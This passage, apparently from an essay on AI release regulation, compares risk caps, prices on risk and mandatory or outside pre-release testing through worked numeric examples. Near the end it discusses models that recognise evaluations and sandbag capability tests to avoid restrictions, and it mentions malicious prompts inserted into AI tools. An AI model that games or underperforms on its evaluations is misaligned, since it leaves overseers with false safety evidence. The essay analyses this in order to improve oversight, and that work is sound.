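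Developers, like building owners, have to pay in advance, because a developer with assets below 1,000 would otherwise release the first version's dangerous model in full. Charging 0.008 × 3,000 = 24 for releasing that model untested would avoid this, and a developer would owe nothing if a perfect test showed the model to be safe. The price does not limit the total risk of a series of releases, though each further release costs more money.

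The last response takes the choice of tests away from the developer. An outside party that counted a catastrophe as a loss of 3,000 would order the perfect test for the first model, but not the test that moves a 5.1% chance of danger to 4.9% or 5.3%. It would need early access to the model and enough skill to bring out its capabilities, and it would have to stay independent of the developer while possibly depending on the developer for both. It would also have to keep testing after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a CrowdStrike report that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools in use at more than ninety organisations in 2025, and argues that testing before release cannot reveal such attacks. Someone still has to decide what happens when new evidence puts a model already in use over the cap.

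### Why one might keep the updated cap

A regulator can forbid developers to refuse information, so the incentive to refuse it is not a decisive objection to an updated cap. If the developer of the first model has to take the perfect test, the updated cap leads to the same releases as a price of 3,000, with an expected benefit of 90 and no risk. The test is still worth −10 to the developer, but the developer can no longer refuse it.

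This works almost as well with the imperfect test. At a price of 3,000, the untested release is worth 76, the updated cap with the compulsory test 79.9, and the best response to the test 80.5. The updated cap therefore gains 3.9 over the untested release, out of a possible 4.5.

A price on risk also gives people more to argue about. In the first version, a regulator that weighed benefits against risks would reject limited release of the dangerous model, because its benefit is 40 and its cost is 0.02 × 3,000 = 60. The developer could get permission, despite a risk of twice the cap, by persuading the regulator that the benefit was 60% higher or by lobbying it to cut the price below 2,000. Under a cap, neither the benefit nor the price matters, although the developer can still gain by underestimating the risk.

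This defence of the cap assumes the regulator knows which tests to require. But a developer's staff may be the only people who suspect a particular danger, and they will often have reasons other than money not to look for it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people avoided information that would have made a preferred action harder to justify. In some, participants dividing money used uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Requiring listed tests does not address this kind of avoidance. A price doesn't fully address it either, because it changes what a bad result costs without making the result more comfortable to know.

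### When the probabilities are rough judgements

Nobody can measure the 10% in the example. Experts might agree only that the chance of danger is somewhere between 5% and 15%. For the first model, this puts the risk of full release between 0.4% and 1.2%, which spans the cap. A developer that settles on 12% is allowed to release the model in full and gets 100, while one that settles on 13% is allowed only a limited release and gets 40. No evidence is likely to justify that distinction. Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, objected to probability thresholds in ethics partly because any particular number seems arbitrary, and uncertainty about the probability makes the arbitrariness worse.

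The value of the test is just as unstable under an updated cap:

- at a 5% chance of danger, a perfect test is worth −5
- at 12.5%, it is worth −12.5
- just above 12.5%, it is worth about +47.5
- at 15%, it is worth +45

Whoever chooses the estimate therefore also decides whether the developer wants the test. With a price of 3,000, the value of the test is 140 times the probability of danger, so it rises smoothly from 7 to 21 over the same range. A test costing less than 7 would be worthwhile under every estimate the experts accept.

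Iskandar calls such a range of values an envelope and recommends comparing the whole envelope with the cost of the research. For perfect information and an ordinary decision-maker, the lowest value always occurs at one of the extreme estimates, so an analyst only has to check those. That shortcut fails under an updated cap. Here the extreme estimates give values of −5 and +45, but the lowest value, −12.5, occurs at an intermediate estimate.

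A regulator could require the developer to use the most pessimistic estimate. With that estimate at 15%, the developer could not release the first model in full without a test, so it would want one. But the rule would also encourage developers to argue about which estimates were reasonable enough to include, and to overvalue any test that might rule out the highest one.

### Tests a model may recognise

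Every calculation so far assumes that the test's error rates are known. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that evaluations rely on a model's behaviour in tests being informative about its effects in use. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some models in experiments scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A model is in the same situation under any rule that stops a release after a bad result.

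In the riskier version of the example, a developer who gets no alarm from the imperfect test calculates a 4.5% chance that the model is dangerous and a 0.89% risk from full release. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would otherwise catch recognise it and raise no alarm. The test then catches only 30% of dangerous models, and the correct figures are

P(dangerous | no alarm) = 0.07/0.925 ≈ 7.6%

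P(catastrophe | full release) ≈ 0.076 × 20% ≈ 1.5%

The developer believes it has met the 1% cap but has actually exceeded it by half. Neither making the test compulsory nor having an outside party run the same test would help.

A cautious developer could assume that a dangerous model is no more likely to raise an alarm than a safe one. The chance of danger then stays at 10% whatever the test result, and only limited release satisfies the cap. To justify full release, the developer would need evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves when tested, such as an analysis of its design.
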